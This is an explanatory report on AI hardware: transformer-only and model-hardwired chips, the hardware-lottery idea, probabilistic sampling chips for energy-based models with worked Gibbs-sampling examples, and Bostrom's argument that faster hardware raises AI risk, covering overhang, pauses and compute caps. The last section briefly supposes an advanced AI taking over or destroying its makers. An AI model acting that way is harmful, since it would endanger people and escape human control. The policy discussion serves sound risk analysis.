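In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Etched estimated that only about 3 per cent of the transistors on Nvidia's H100 GPU multiply matrices, and that most of the rest make the chip programmable. A chip for one architecture could use much of that space for arithmetic. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s. It also admitted that the chips would be "useless" if state-space models or another architecture replaced the transformer.

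Etched explicitly based its business case for Sohu on Hooker's idea, writing "We believe in the hardware lottery". It argued that once transformer-specific chips were on sale, a better architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. If Sohu were ten times as fast as a GPU, a rival that needed a fifth of the transformer's operations would still take twice as long. Etched added that laboratories would take fewer risks with new architectures as training runs grew more expensive, and that the popular software for running models was already written for transformers. Sohu could not train models, so its speed would have put rival architectures at a disadvantage only when running trained models.

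The hardware that Etched has now delivered is less specialised. In June 2026, Etched (2026) announced a working chip that ran Mamba as well as the transformers DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and said the system could support "models of all shapes". In August, Etched (2026) said it had shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street, and that its systems were already running "non-transformer designs". Neither announcement mentions Sohu. These are the company's own statements, and Jane Street is an investor as well as a customer. The Russian news report *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд* (2026) notes that Etched has not disclosed any independent speed measurements.

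The company does not explain the change, but Yazdanbakhsh gives a likely reason. Chips take two to three years to develop, while algorithms can change in weeks or months. Hardware built for the transformers of 2020 may therefore not suit those of 2025 if they use a new form of attention, so a chip that is too specialised can become obsolete even if transformers remain the dominant architecture.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has gone much further by putting the weights of one model permanently into the silicon. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small transformer, and does not need to fetch weights from memory. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim of about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as fast as an H200, and notes that nobody had published an independent test. Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* says the chip is already close to the largest size manufacturers can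 print, although the model has only eight billion parameters. Current models with hundreds of billions would not fit. The company plans a second generation, HC2, for around the end of 2026 and says it will run leading models. It also wants to cut the time it takes to turn a model into a chip to two months, which could let chips follow changes in architecture instead of holding them back.

Nvidia has been adapting its general-purpose GPUs too. The exponentials in attention became a bottleneck on its Blackwell chips, because matrix multiplication had sped up much more than the circuits that calculate exponentials. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, the next version, Blackwell Ultra, doubled the speed of those circuits for the main attention instructions. Nvidia reports that Rubin calculates exponentials two to four times as fast as the original Blackwell, depending on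 the number format.

To speed up generation, Nvidia bought technology from the chip company Groq. Each Groq chip has a bandwidth of 150 trillion bytes a second, about seven times Rubin's, but only 500 megabytes of memory, according to Peddie, so a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*, reports that racks of 256 chips entered full production in August and should begin operating at a cloud company later in the year. They will work alongside GPUs, mainly to generate tokens. Autoregressive generation was the transformer's main weakness on existing chips, so this hardware removes an advantage that a rival such as text diffusion might have had.

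### Hooker's prediction since 2020

Hooker expected hardware to fragment, and it has. As of October 2026, according to AI Central's *Some Assembly Required*, Nvidia sells separate systems for different AI workloads, AMD offers racks that can run without GPUs, and the start-up Tenstorrent has raised $1.5 billion for a processor based on an open standard.

Most of the money still goes to hardware for the same kinds of model, which fits her prediction. Her essay listed optical and neuromorphic chips among the risky directions that would struggle for funding. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, and many of them compute only when a signal arrives. Peddie writes that none of them runs a large language model efficiently, and he expects neither neuromorphic nor optical chips to displace Nvidia before 2028. He considers optical chips the more serious challenger in data centres because they can multiply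 matrices for existing transformers. This suggests that the best commercial prospects for optical chips are also in running transformers.

The prediction has been less accurate for other architectures that can use large matrix multiplications. State-space models train in parallel on ordinary GPUs, and a company that once promised a transformer-only chip now advertises support for them. So the hardware lottery mostly favours models built from large matrix multiplications over models that aren't, and an energy-based model can be either kind.

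### Whether transformers won on merit

An obvious objection is that transformers are simply better. The time a laboratory needs to reach a given loss is the number of operations divided by the usable speed of the chip, so for an older architecture A and a newer one B:

time for A / time for B = (operations for A / operations for B) × (usable speed for B / usable speed for A)

The first ratio roughly measures merit, and the second measures fit with the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues measured the first and found that LSTMs needed 7.9 to 29 times as many operations as transformers, a result that does not depend on chip speed. If the LSTM also ran at a third of the transformer's speed (an invented figure), it would need about 24 to 87 times as much chip time, so the hardware would have tripled the transformer's existing lead.

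Counting operations doesn't completely remove the influence of hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a design that runs well on existing chips attracts more experiments, better software and more investment, and so becomes better than it would otherwise have been. This effect seems to have been modest for the transformer, since the improvements researchers added after 2017 gained little in the same tests. The loop may have mattered more for the LSTM. Researchers might have improved it if they had worked on it as hard as they did on the transformer, and a comparison with a plain LSTM can't rule that out.

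Matrix multiplication owes its success partly to hardware and partly to its generality. *Changing Base Without Losing Pace* points out that it can express many other useful operations, including convolution and attention. So a chip that does it well can run a wide range of networks.

Few people train a design at large scale if existing chips run it badly, so it is harder to tell whether such a design is worse or just poorly suited to the chips. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. As with Energy-Based Transformers, a fair test would compare the designs after equal numbers of operations, since a poor result in hours or dollars alone would not show that a design is worse. As *The Giant Hippocampus* argues, the hardware lottery also does not prove that the neglected alternatives to the transformer were superior.

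## The view that chips built for sampling will favour energy-based models

Existing chips run energy-based models poorly when those models have to resample on-off units one at a time. Supporters of sampling chips, which draw random samples from electrical noise, think this is the main reason such models have stayed small. They think hardware designed for sampling would make them competitive.

### The case for a new kind of chip

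Extropic, a start-up near Boston founded in 2022, makes the most ambitious version of this case. In *Ushering in the Thermodynamic Future*, an early statement of its plans, the company says that energy-based models have stayed out of commercial products because sampling is difficult. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress noise so that its bits don't flip by accident. When an algorithm needs random numbers, the chip uses additional energy to calculate them.

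Extropic also applies Hooker's hardware lottery to the whole field. Its introduction to the technology, *TSU 101* (2025), points out that generating a text or an image means sampling from a distribution. Today's models do very little of this work by random sampling. Extropic argues that this is because researchers designed them for GPUs, which multiply matrices well and sample badly. It expects better sampling algorithms to appear once hardware built for sampling exists.

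The company's other argument is about electricity. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) says that most of the energy in a CPU or GPU goes into moving bits along wires, and that the energy needed to charge a wire has hardly fallen in a decade. A sampling chip keeps each variable in the circuit that updates it, and each circuit exchanges signals only with nearby circuits. If electricity becomes the main limit on AI, a model that suits such a chip could be cheaper to run than a transformer, even if the transformer is the better design on a GPU.

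Normal Computing, a New York start-up founded by former Google staff, makes a similar argument for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. Coles (2026), writing for the company in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, argues that conventional chips do three kinds of extra work because they are deterministic. They suppress physical noise, calculate artificial noise, and keep all their parts synchronised. An algorithm that uses randomness anyway could avoid all three.

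### How the chip draws a sample

The basic component is the p-bit, or probabilistic bit. Its output voltage wanders at random between two levels, which stand for +1 and −1, and a control voltage sets how much of the time it spends at each. One p-bit is therefore just a random number generator with adjustable odds. A sampling chip contains many of them, and the odds for each depend on the current states of its neighbours:

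P(s_i = +1) = σ(2(Σ_j J_ij s_j + h_i))

Here s_i is the state of p-bit i, and the sum runs over its neighbours j. The bias h_i pulls the p-bit towards one state, whatever the states of its neighbours. The coupling J_ij makes p-bits i and j tend to agree if it is positive and disagree if it is negative. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The 2 appears because the states are +1 and −1; designers who use 1 and 0 can absorb it into the biases and couplings.

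This rule is Gibbs sampling for an energy function in which every pair of neighbours and every bias adds one term:

E(s) = −Σ_pairs J_ij s_i s_j − Σ_i h_i s_i

Computer scientists call this model a Boltzmann machine, and physicists call it an Ising model. The chip draws a sample from it as follows.

1. The user loads the couplings and biases, which training has fixed in advance.
2. Every p-bit starts in an arbitrary state.
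3. Each cell reads its neighbours' states and adds them up, weighted by the couplings. A small network of resistors can do this by adding currents.
4. The total sets the control voltage, the p-bit settles into a new random state, and the cell stores that state.
5. After enough rounds of steps 3 and 4, the user reads out all the states. Together they make one sample.

Two connected p-bits should not update at the same time, because each one's update depends on the other's current state. Designers solve this by wiring the p-bits like a checkerboard, with black ones connected only to white ones. All the black p-bits update at once, then all the white ones, so a round takes no longer on a chip with a million p-bits than on one with a hundred.

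Extropic's introduction uses an example with two p-bits, A and B. The coupling between them is 0.5, and their biases are −1 for A and +1 for B. The chip never calculates the energies or exact probabilities in the table. The last two columns show how likely each state is if the chip starts in the least likely state, with A at +1 and B at −1, and then updates A and B in turn.

| A | B | Energy | Exact probability | After one round | After two rounds |
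|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | −1.5 | 57% | 70% | 58% |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 21% | 26% | 21% |
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 21% | 5% | 20% |
| +1 | −1 | 2.5 | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

In the first round, the total for A is 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = −1.5, so A becomes +1 with probability σ(−3), or about 5 per cent. If A becomes −1, the total for B is 0.5 × (−1) + 1 = 0.5, so B becomes +1 with probability σ(1), or about 73 per cent. After three rounds, every probability is within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact value.

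### Why good models are slow to sample

The mixing time is the number of rounds a sampler needs before its starting point has almost no effect on its samples. It is short in this example because the p-bits can move freely between states. If the biases are removed and the coupling is raised to 5, the two p-bits almost always match, and they should spend about half their time both at +1 and half both at −1. To move between these two states, one p-bit has to flip before the other, which happens about once in 22,000 updates. At a coupling of 10, it happens about once in 485 million. The waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier between the two states.

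Real data produce barriers like this. Extropic points out that the internet has many pictures of dogs and many of airplanes, but very few of anything in between. An energy function that fits these pictures well has one deep valley for dogs and another for airplanes, and a sampler that starts in one valley rarely reaches the other.

The better a single energy function fits complicated data, the longer it takes to sample. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) call this the mixing–expressivity tradeoff in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. The team, most of whom work at Extropic and one at MIT, argue that earlier sampling hardware failed to catch on partly because its designers tried to fit all the data with one energy function. A faster p-bit makes each update quicker, but the number of updates needed can still grow without practical limit.

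The problem also disrupts training that relies on sampling. As the model fits its training data better, the sampler gets stuck more often, and its samples stop representing the model. In the team's experiments, the images from a single energy-based model improved at first, then got worse.

### A chain of easier distributions

Extropic's solution borrows from diffusion models. The training program randomly flips pixels in real images, step by step, until only noise remains. A separate energy-based model learns to undo each step. To generate an image, the chip starts with random bits and samples from the models one after another, each taking the previous result as its input. Extropic calls this chain of models a denoising thermodynamic model.

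At each step, the probability of a cleaner image x, given a noisier image y, is

P(x | y) ∝ Σ_z exp(−[E_noise(x, y) + E_learned(x, z)])

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The first energy is low when the cleaner image resembles the noisier one. The second is low when the cleaner image looks like the training data at that level of noise. The second energy also depends on hidden bits, z, which are not part of the image but let the model represent more complicated patterns.

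The first energy makes sampling faster. For the two p-bits with a coupling of 5, suppose both bits of the noisy input are +1 and the input pulls each p-bit towards +1 with a strength of 4. A pair that starts with both p-bits at −1 now takes about 8 updates to begin crossing over, instead of about 22,000. The pull removes the barrier by ruling out one of the two valleys, so the sampler doesn't have to move between them. The model as a whole can still produce both kinds of image, because different random starts lead to different valleys.

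In a chain with very many steps, each step needs to make only a tiny change, which an ordinary neural network can do without energy-based sampling, as in standard diffusion models. Too few steps would bring back the high barriers. Jelinčič and colleagues used between two and eight steps, and the images improved as they added more. They also had to add a training penalty against each model becoming hard to sample. The training program raises this penalty whenever successive samples grow too similar.

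### The 10,000-fold estimate

In a study published in *npj Unconventional Computing* in July 2026, Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that a chip of their design could match the image quality of standard image-generating neural networks running on a GPU, using about one ten-thousandth of the energy per image. Their main test used Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, which they reduced to pure black and white. They scored image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images.

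The estimate comes mostly from one formula:

energy per image = steps × rounds per step × cells × energy per cell update

The team typically used models with a grid of 70 × 70 cells, and assumed 250 rounds per step and about 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per update. With eight steps, generating an image would use about 20 billionths of a joule. It would take about 0.4 milliseconds at the measured speed of the noise circuit.

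Only part of this rests on measurements of real hardware.

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How the p-bit's odds respond to the control voltage | measured on a chip |
| Time for a p-bit to settle, about 100 billionths of a second | measured on a chip |
| Energy the p-bit uses, and the effect of manufacturing flaws | circuit simulation with the factory's own models |
| Energy for adding up neighbours' states, timing and communication | physical models and estimates |
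| Quality of the generated images | simulation of the chip on a GPU |
| Energy used by the rival models | number of operations divided by the GPU's rated efficiency |

The last row understates the GPU's energy use, which in practice is higher than its rating suggests. Extropic paid an independent researcher to repeat the study, and the code is public. Both help to confirm the image quality, but confirming the energy figure requires a working chip.

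The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it doesn't show that a given model uses 10,000 times less energy on the new hardware, or how much of the saving comes from physical noise. A digital chip with the same grid of cells would also avoid most long-distance communication, so a fair test of the noise circuit would run the same sampling algorithm on both chips. Coles thinks a conventional digital chip designed for the job would close only part of the gap, but gives no figure.

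The benchmark also suits the hardware unusually well, because each black-and-white pixel fits in one p-bit. For greyscale images, the team had to combine several p-bits per pixel, which produced visible speckles. They write that reducing data to on-off values will not work in general.

Jelinčič and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A neural network compressed the pictures into bits, a denoising model generated new bits, and the network turned them back into pictures. The results matched those of a conventional image generator whose network was about ten times larger. They estimated the total energy saving at roughly tenfold, which was a thousand times smaller than the saving on a slightly easier task.

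A general rule about partial speed-ups explains most of this drop. If a share f of the original energy still goes into work on an ordinary chip, and the sampling chip does the rest with s times less energy, then

total saving = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f is 10 per cent, the total energy saving is at most tenfold, even if the sampling chip uses no energy. To save much more than that on colour photographs, Extropic would have to shrink the neural network further. Extropic once used the same rule against rival chip companies, arguing that faster arithmetic could speed up deep learning at most about fourfold while a quarter of the time went into moving data.

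### Normal Computing's circuits

Normal Computing's first machine solves a linear algebra problem instead of generating images. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) describes the machine, a circuit board with eight cells. Each cell contains a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor, which together produce an oscillating voltage. Adjustable connections link every cell to every other.

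The board behaves like a set of weights joined by springs. Its energy is ½xᵀAx, where x lists the eight voltages and the matrix A gives the connection strengths. Noise makes the voltages fluctuate, and they follow a bell-shaped distribution whose covariance matrix (how much each voltage varies, and how much each pair varies together) is proportional to the inverse of A. To invert a matrix, the user sets the connections to match it, waits, and measures the fluctuations.

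For two cells with A = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], each voltage would have a variance of about 0.67 in suitable units, and their covariance would be about 0.33. These are the entries of the inverse matrix. Normal Computing's *A First Demonstration of Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion* explains that one long run gives the same statistics as many separate runs, so the circuit never has to restart. But making the random error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many independent measurements.

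The natural noise in the circuit was too weak to move the voltages, so Normal's team had to add artificial noise from a random-number generator. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* gives this as one reason the board doesn't itself demonstrate an energy saving. The team calculated that a much larger version would eventually be faster and more efficient than digital hardware. Extropic had already written that artificial noise on a circuit board "erodes" the savings, leaving performance about the same as running the algorithm digitally. It also argued that digital chips are already very good at sampling bell-shaped distributions, so a new device has to handle more complicated ones. Extropic was promoting a rival design, but both points apply to the eight-cell board.

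Normal's next machine, CN101, is a silicon chip made by standard methods. It represents numbers digitally and updates them at random, and its parts run on separate clocks. ARIA, the British government agency that helped fund the work, reports in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) that the first chip passed its first test in August 2025. Coles describes later results, presented by Normal at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, in which one chip generated handwritten digits. Six chips together generated small colour CIFAR-10 pictures, with a pixel error of about 0.06 compared with an ordinary high-precision calculation.

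These results come from real chips, so they are stronger evidence of working hardware than Extropic's simulated images. But they are the company's own, and Coles calls them small-scale. He reports that running all the layers of the network at once took 62 times fewer clock cycles than running them in order. This compares two ways of using CN101, so it doesn't show how the chip compares with a GPU. He gives no energy measurement. The thousandfold efficiency gain often cited in coverage of the chip is a target on the company's roadmap, according to ARIA. ARIA adds that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale or where noise starts to spoil the calculation. Harold, in *Silicon meets serendipity*, also expects scaling to large models to be a long-term challenge.

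CN101 only weakly supports the idea that such chips favour energy-based models. It ran types of neural network that researchers already use on GPUs. Coles criticises p-bits because they require users to train new models, and says Normal builds "for the models people already run". The company now focuses on language-model inference, where it hopes to do the heaviest calculations inside the memory.

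### Whitelam's simulated computer

The largest efficiency figure comes from Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. His paper *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), which *Physical Review Letters* published in January 2026, describes a network of connected units that noise keeps in constant motion. He simulated pictures dissolving into noise, then adjusted the connections to make the network as likely as possible to produce the sequence in reverse. Starting from noise, the trained network formed shapes like handwritten digits. The connections hold everything the network has learned, so no separate neural network guides it.

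The training method also minimises the heat that the network should give off. Quanta Magazine reports a rough comparison in which the network would release about 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network doing the same task. Whitelam simulated the thermodynamic computer on an ordinary one, although Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* describes it as having been built.

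Whitelam's figure is better read as an indication of what physics allows than as a forecast for a product, because real circuits would probably fall far short of it. Thermal noise at room temperature has a natural energy scale of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Extropic's estimate of 2 femtojoules per cell update is about half a million times larger, because a transistor circuit also has to add up signals, keep time and send its state to its neighbours.

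Whitelam told Quanta Magazine that thermodynamic designs so far are only as capable as small neural networks from around 1990. In his related study with Casert, which Molecular Foundry (2026) summarises, simulated thermodynamic units classified 93 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. He expects larger circuits and more training to help, but says this "remains to be seen".

### The hardware so far

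University groups have been building p-bit machines for years, often using magnetic devices as the source of noise. Jelinčič and colleagues object that manufacturers have not yet combined such devices closely with transistors in commercial chips. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have so far assembled these prototypes by hand, and presents a new circuit as a solution. Kerem Çamsarı's group at UC Santa Barbara has a programmable machine with a million p-bits. In the university's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, he says the real question is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed at the tasks it suits.

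Extropic has shipped dozens of desktop test systems built around its first chip, X0, which contains only a few p-bits and related circuits. In summer 2026 it announced that it had finished designing its first large chip, Z1, and sent it for manufacture. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) says Z1 has 269,568 p-bits, takes more than 50 million samples a second and uses less than one watt. Customers are due to get early access in 2027, and the company has a letter of intent from the US government for up to $75 million. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) more cautiously describes the work as basic research, with a commercial chip apparently years away.

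As of October 2026, Extropic's figures for Z1 are specifications, and they don't establish how much energy each update uses. If every p-bit updates 50 million times a second, the chip makes about 13.5 trillion updates a second. At 2 femtojoules per update, it would draw about 0.03 watts. If it drew a full watt, each update would use about 74 femtojoules, and the 10,000-fold saving would shrink to about 270-fold. Measuring Z1's power while it generates images would narrow this range and provide the first direct test of the main claim.

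### Which models would gain

A sampling chip saves energy on models that mainly perform very many simple random updates, each depending on only a few others. Extropic claims that Z1 is up to 10,000 times more energy efficient "for the right workloads". Each p-bit on Z1 connects to sixteen others. Connecting every p-bit to every other would take about 36 billion links, and the long wires would bring back the communication overhead that the design is meant to avoid.

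Many energy-based models don't fit this description. For example, a sampling chip could supply random noise for the search in Gladstone and colleagues' Energy-Based Transformer, but nearly all the computation would still be matrix multiplication.

| Model | Main work | Likely benefit from a sampling chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Boltzmann machine | random updates | large, if it mixes quickly |
| Denoising chain on black-and-white images | random updates | about 10,000-fold, as Jelinčič and colleagues estimate |
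| Denoising chain with a neural network on colour images | both | about tenfold, by the same team's estimate |
| Energy-Based Transformer | matrix multiplication | small |
| Autoregressive transformer | matrix multiplication, then one random draw per token | small |

The benefits in the last two rows assume the design stays the same. Extropic has since proposed transformer-like models with sparse connections for Z1, and other researchers are looking for ways to divide the work differently between the neural network and the sampler. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) points out that nothing in a diffusion model fixes how much of the computation each does. In its hybrid system, a network on a GPU computes probabilities for each part of an answer, and p-bits then make neighbouring parts consistent with one another. The chip helps more when a designer can move more of the work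 to the p-bits without making the answers worse.

So the hardware favours sparse sampling over dense matrix arithmetic, and only some energy-based models work that way. It is much less certain whether those models can handle harder tasks. When Jelinčič and colleagues added hidden bits without adding connections, performance sometimes fell. They see no good reason why the connections that are easiest to wire on a chip should match the patterns in complicated data, and they expect sampling hardware to scale as one part of a larger system that includes ordinary neural networks. In such a system, much of any future improvement in GPUs would help the energy-based model too.

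## The view that faster hardware makes AI less safe, and the replies

In 2002, Nick Bostrom listed information technology in general among the technologies to promote. By 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*, he had concluded that progress in hardware is probably bad, because it brings powerful AI sooner and makes careless ways of building it more likely to succeed. His argument doesn't depend on which architecture the hardware favours.

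### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book's fourteenth chapter, summarises the argument. It has four premises:

1. More hardware brings machine intelligence sooner.
2. It lets people build machine intelligence with less understanding of how it works.
3. It makes them more likely to use brute-force methods, which replace insight with computing power.
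4. It enlarges the hardware overhang, the computing power already in place that a new algorithm could exploit at once. The first machine intelligence could then improve very quickly.

The earlier arrival of AI is bad only if waiting is fairly safe. Bostrom distinguished state risks, which people face for as long as they stay in their present situation, from step risks, which they face once, when they make a transition. A year's delay makes people safer if it reduces the risk of the transition to AI by more than the risk from other dangers during that year. Suppose, using invented figures, that another year of safety research would cut the transition risk from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Waiting would be worth it if the other dangers came to 0.1 per cent a year, but not if they came to 1 per cent. Bostrom thought the state risks were comparatively low.

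*Superintelligence 27* reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no civilisation that has spread among them, so some step towards such a civilisation must be extremely unlikely. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a takeover by AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers. Other dangers would then be worse than Bostrom assumed, and waiting would be riskier. This argument is a weak guide to hardware policy because the unlikely step may lie in the past, for example at the origin of life, and because, as one reader replied, an AI could destroy its makers without leaving the planet.

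Bostrom saw one advantage in a large hardware overhang. Very fast progress would make a single power more likely to end up in control, which he preferred to several powers competing. But people would have less time to respond and less chance to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Small projects, which he expected to care less about safety, would also have a better chance of developing advanced AI first.

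The danger from overhang depends on how quickly AI could improve itself. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that Bostrom and others who expect an explosive increase rely on implausible assumptions about growth. If this is right, it weakens the premise about overhang, but not those about time and understanding.

### The routes Bostrom preferred

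Bostrom explained his objection to brute force in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He preferred AI that programmers work out mathematically from first principles, because they would have to understand it deeply and might be able to prove theorems about its behaviour. He compared this to working out the answers to an exam yourself, and building AI from ideas borrowed from the brain to copying a classmate, since the borrowed parts may work even if the builders don't know why.

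Brute-force search has the same fault. Bostrom's example was genetic algorithms, which make random changes to many candidate programs and keep the most successful. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical recipe for a superintelligent agent that would need more computing power than is physically possible. Bostrom wrote that, as far as anyone can tell, it would destroy the world. Real projects fall between AIXI and a fully understood design, and more hardware lets them succeed with less insight.

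Bostrom was less sure about whole brain emulation, which would slice up a human brain, scan it and simulate it on a computer. An emulation might inherit human values. But a copy could be accurate enough to do useful work without being accurate enough to preserve those values, and humans are often unkind. People might also face a second transition later, from emulations to AI. He also worried that research on emulation would produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation. That would be a worse result, because a brain-inspired AI can lack both an emulation's likeness to a person and the clarity of a mathematical design.

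He most favoured improving human intelligence first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He accepted that this would bring AI somewhat earlier. So he did not put delaying AI above all else, and he cared a great deal about how well its builders understood their work.

### How language models were built

| Route | Bostrom's view in 2014 | Its part in today's language models |
|---|---|---|
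| Mathematical design | desirable | small; theory guides training but doesn't specify what the model learns |
| Brain-inspired design | undesirable | large, in the loose sense that they are neural networks |
| Brute-force search | undesirable | large amounts of compute, but mostly not genetic algorithms |
| Whole brain emulation | unclear overall | none |

*Superintelligence Reading Group*, a summary of the book's first chapter, mentions neural networks and genetic algorithms together as the methods that replaced hand-written symbolic rules around the 1990s. Only neural networks went on to produce large language models. They are trained by calculating which way to adjust each weight, which is far more efficient than trying random changes but still uses an enormous amount of compute.

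The premise about timing has held up well. AI laboratories reached current capabilities by training with more and more compute, and most of the measured progress in algorithms depended on that growth in compute.

So has the premise about understanding. Developers choose an architecture and a training goal, and the training program finds the weights. Nobody can prove the kind of theorem Bostrom wanted about the resulting model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that a model's measured performance improves steadily while new abilities can appear abruptly, and that developers may learn of some dangerous ones only after release. But language models learn from human writing and can reason in words, which a commenter on the 2023 forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* thinks makes them unusually easy to instruct and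 monitor. Bostrom's ranking did not include poorly understood systems that explain themselves in ordinary language, whether or not those explanations are reliable.

The overhang took a different form from the one he described. Laboratories have put new chips to work quickly, so no large unused stock was waiting for the first capable algorithm. The overhang arose instead because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A reader of an article by the research group AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run it on about eight. At those figures, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies of GPT-4 as soon as training finished.

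Small projects did not reach the frontier first. According to Pilz and colleagues, training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Cheaper chips lowered the cost of each operation, but the leading companies increased their spending even faster.

### Whether holding hardware back creates an overhang

Opponents of restrictions use the idea of overhang to argue against Bostrom. They argue that if a government stops laboratories from training larger models for several years while chips keep improving, the laboratories could suddenly train much larger models when the ban ends. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new level of ability.

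This argument applies to limits on how laboratories use chips. As Zach Stein-Perlman points out in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it doesn't apply to a policy that raises the cost of compute. If chips improve more slowly, no stock of better chips builds up. A restriction on hardware could still cause a jump if a government kept chip prices high and then suddenly let them fall.

A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated how large the jump could be after a three-year pause on large training runs. He assumed that a new generation of chips would arrive every year, each four times as fast as the last, that algorithms would improve equally fast, and that spending would double each year. The other column of the table uses slower rates from Pilz and colleagues and from Forethought.

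| Growth over three years | Reader's estimate | With slower rates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64× | 2.8× (doubling every two years) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 64× | 7× to 27× (doubling every 13 months, or tripling every year) |
| Spending on the largest run | 8× | 8× |
| Combined | about 33,000× | about 150× to 600× |

The reader's estimate is probably much too high, because it requires chips to improve more than twenty times as much as doubling every two years implies. One-off gains, such as shorter number formats, could close part of that gap. A sudden 150-fold jump would still be large.

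*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that it would not. During a pause, companies would invest less in chips, factories, software and research staff, so each of these would have to catch up afterwards. Some readers replied that demand for chips would continue, because people also use them for games and for running existing models. They also thought any realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs. The disagreement is partly about policy design, because a narrow pause leaves more of the inputs growing and so creates more overhang than a broad one.

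Laboratories also learn by doing. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the laboratory did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, so a laboratory that skipped the smaller run would not catch up completely.

There is little historical support for a full rebound. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and a better input then let it catch up. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. A reader of a cross-posted copy, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, suggested that the US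 navy between the world wars was another partial case, though other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

AI Impacts gives several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field they expect to stay restricted. These reasons make a full rebound less likely for AI, but the historical comparison is loose because few technologies have an input like compute, which a company can buy in bulk and turn into better performance within months.

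Even if there is an overhang, safety researchers lose time only if laboratories, while using it up, advance through the same levels of ability faster than they would have without a pause. If that advance takes two years and would also have taken two years without a pause, researchers lose no time at that stage and have gained the length of the pause.

### Whether scarce compute produces better algorithms

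Restrictions might also push researchers towards efficiency. *Archimedes's Shortform* (2025), a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that American export controls may be speeding up AI worldwide. Chinese laboratories that are short of chips work harder on efficient methods, such as those behind DeepSeek's models, and publish them. American companies then use those methods with far more compute.

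The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of progress in algorithms, perhaps the most important. He guessed that an AI company would value doubling its compute about as much as having its staff work 1.6 times as fast, or perhaps only 1.35 times. Well-enforced controls could cut Chinese companies' compute to a third. If his guess holds for a cut of that size, the effect would be like slowing every researcher to roughly 50 or 60 per cent of normal speed. Archimedes accepted that the controls slow China and that this probably outweighs the benefit of its different research priorities, but did not know how to quantify the trade-off.

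Greenblatt's reply is more convincing for research as a whole, though these are guesses. A shortage can still speed up a particular line of work, so a restriction may change which architectures people develop. One reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* feared that a pause on large language models would move research towards kinds of AI that are harder to align with the goals people intend. The reader also saw a possible benefit, because laboratories might instead build better agents from existing models whose reasoning people can follow.

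### Caps on training compute

If better algorithms depend on scale, as the LSTM comparison suggests, a limit on training compute also limits what they can achieve. Forethought draws this inference about a proposed international agreement to cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. If so, after five years a run at the cap would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations with the original algorithms.

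Forethought estimates that efficiency at fixed compute doubles only about every 13 months. At that rate, five years of progress would bring a run at the cap up to about 2.5 × 10²⁵. Most of that estimate comes from the switch to transformers, which laboratories have already made, so the cap might remain effective for even longer. Governments would then have less reason to ban research on algorithms, a measure the proposal itself calls "controversial and normally a bad idea".

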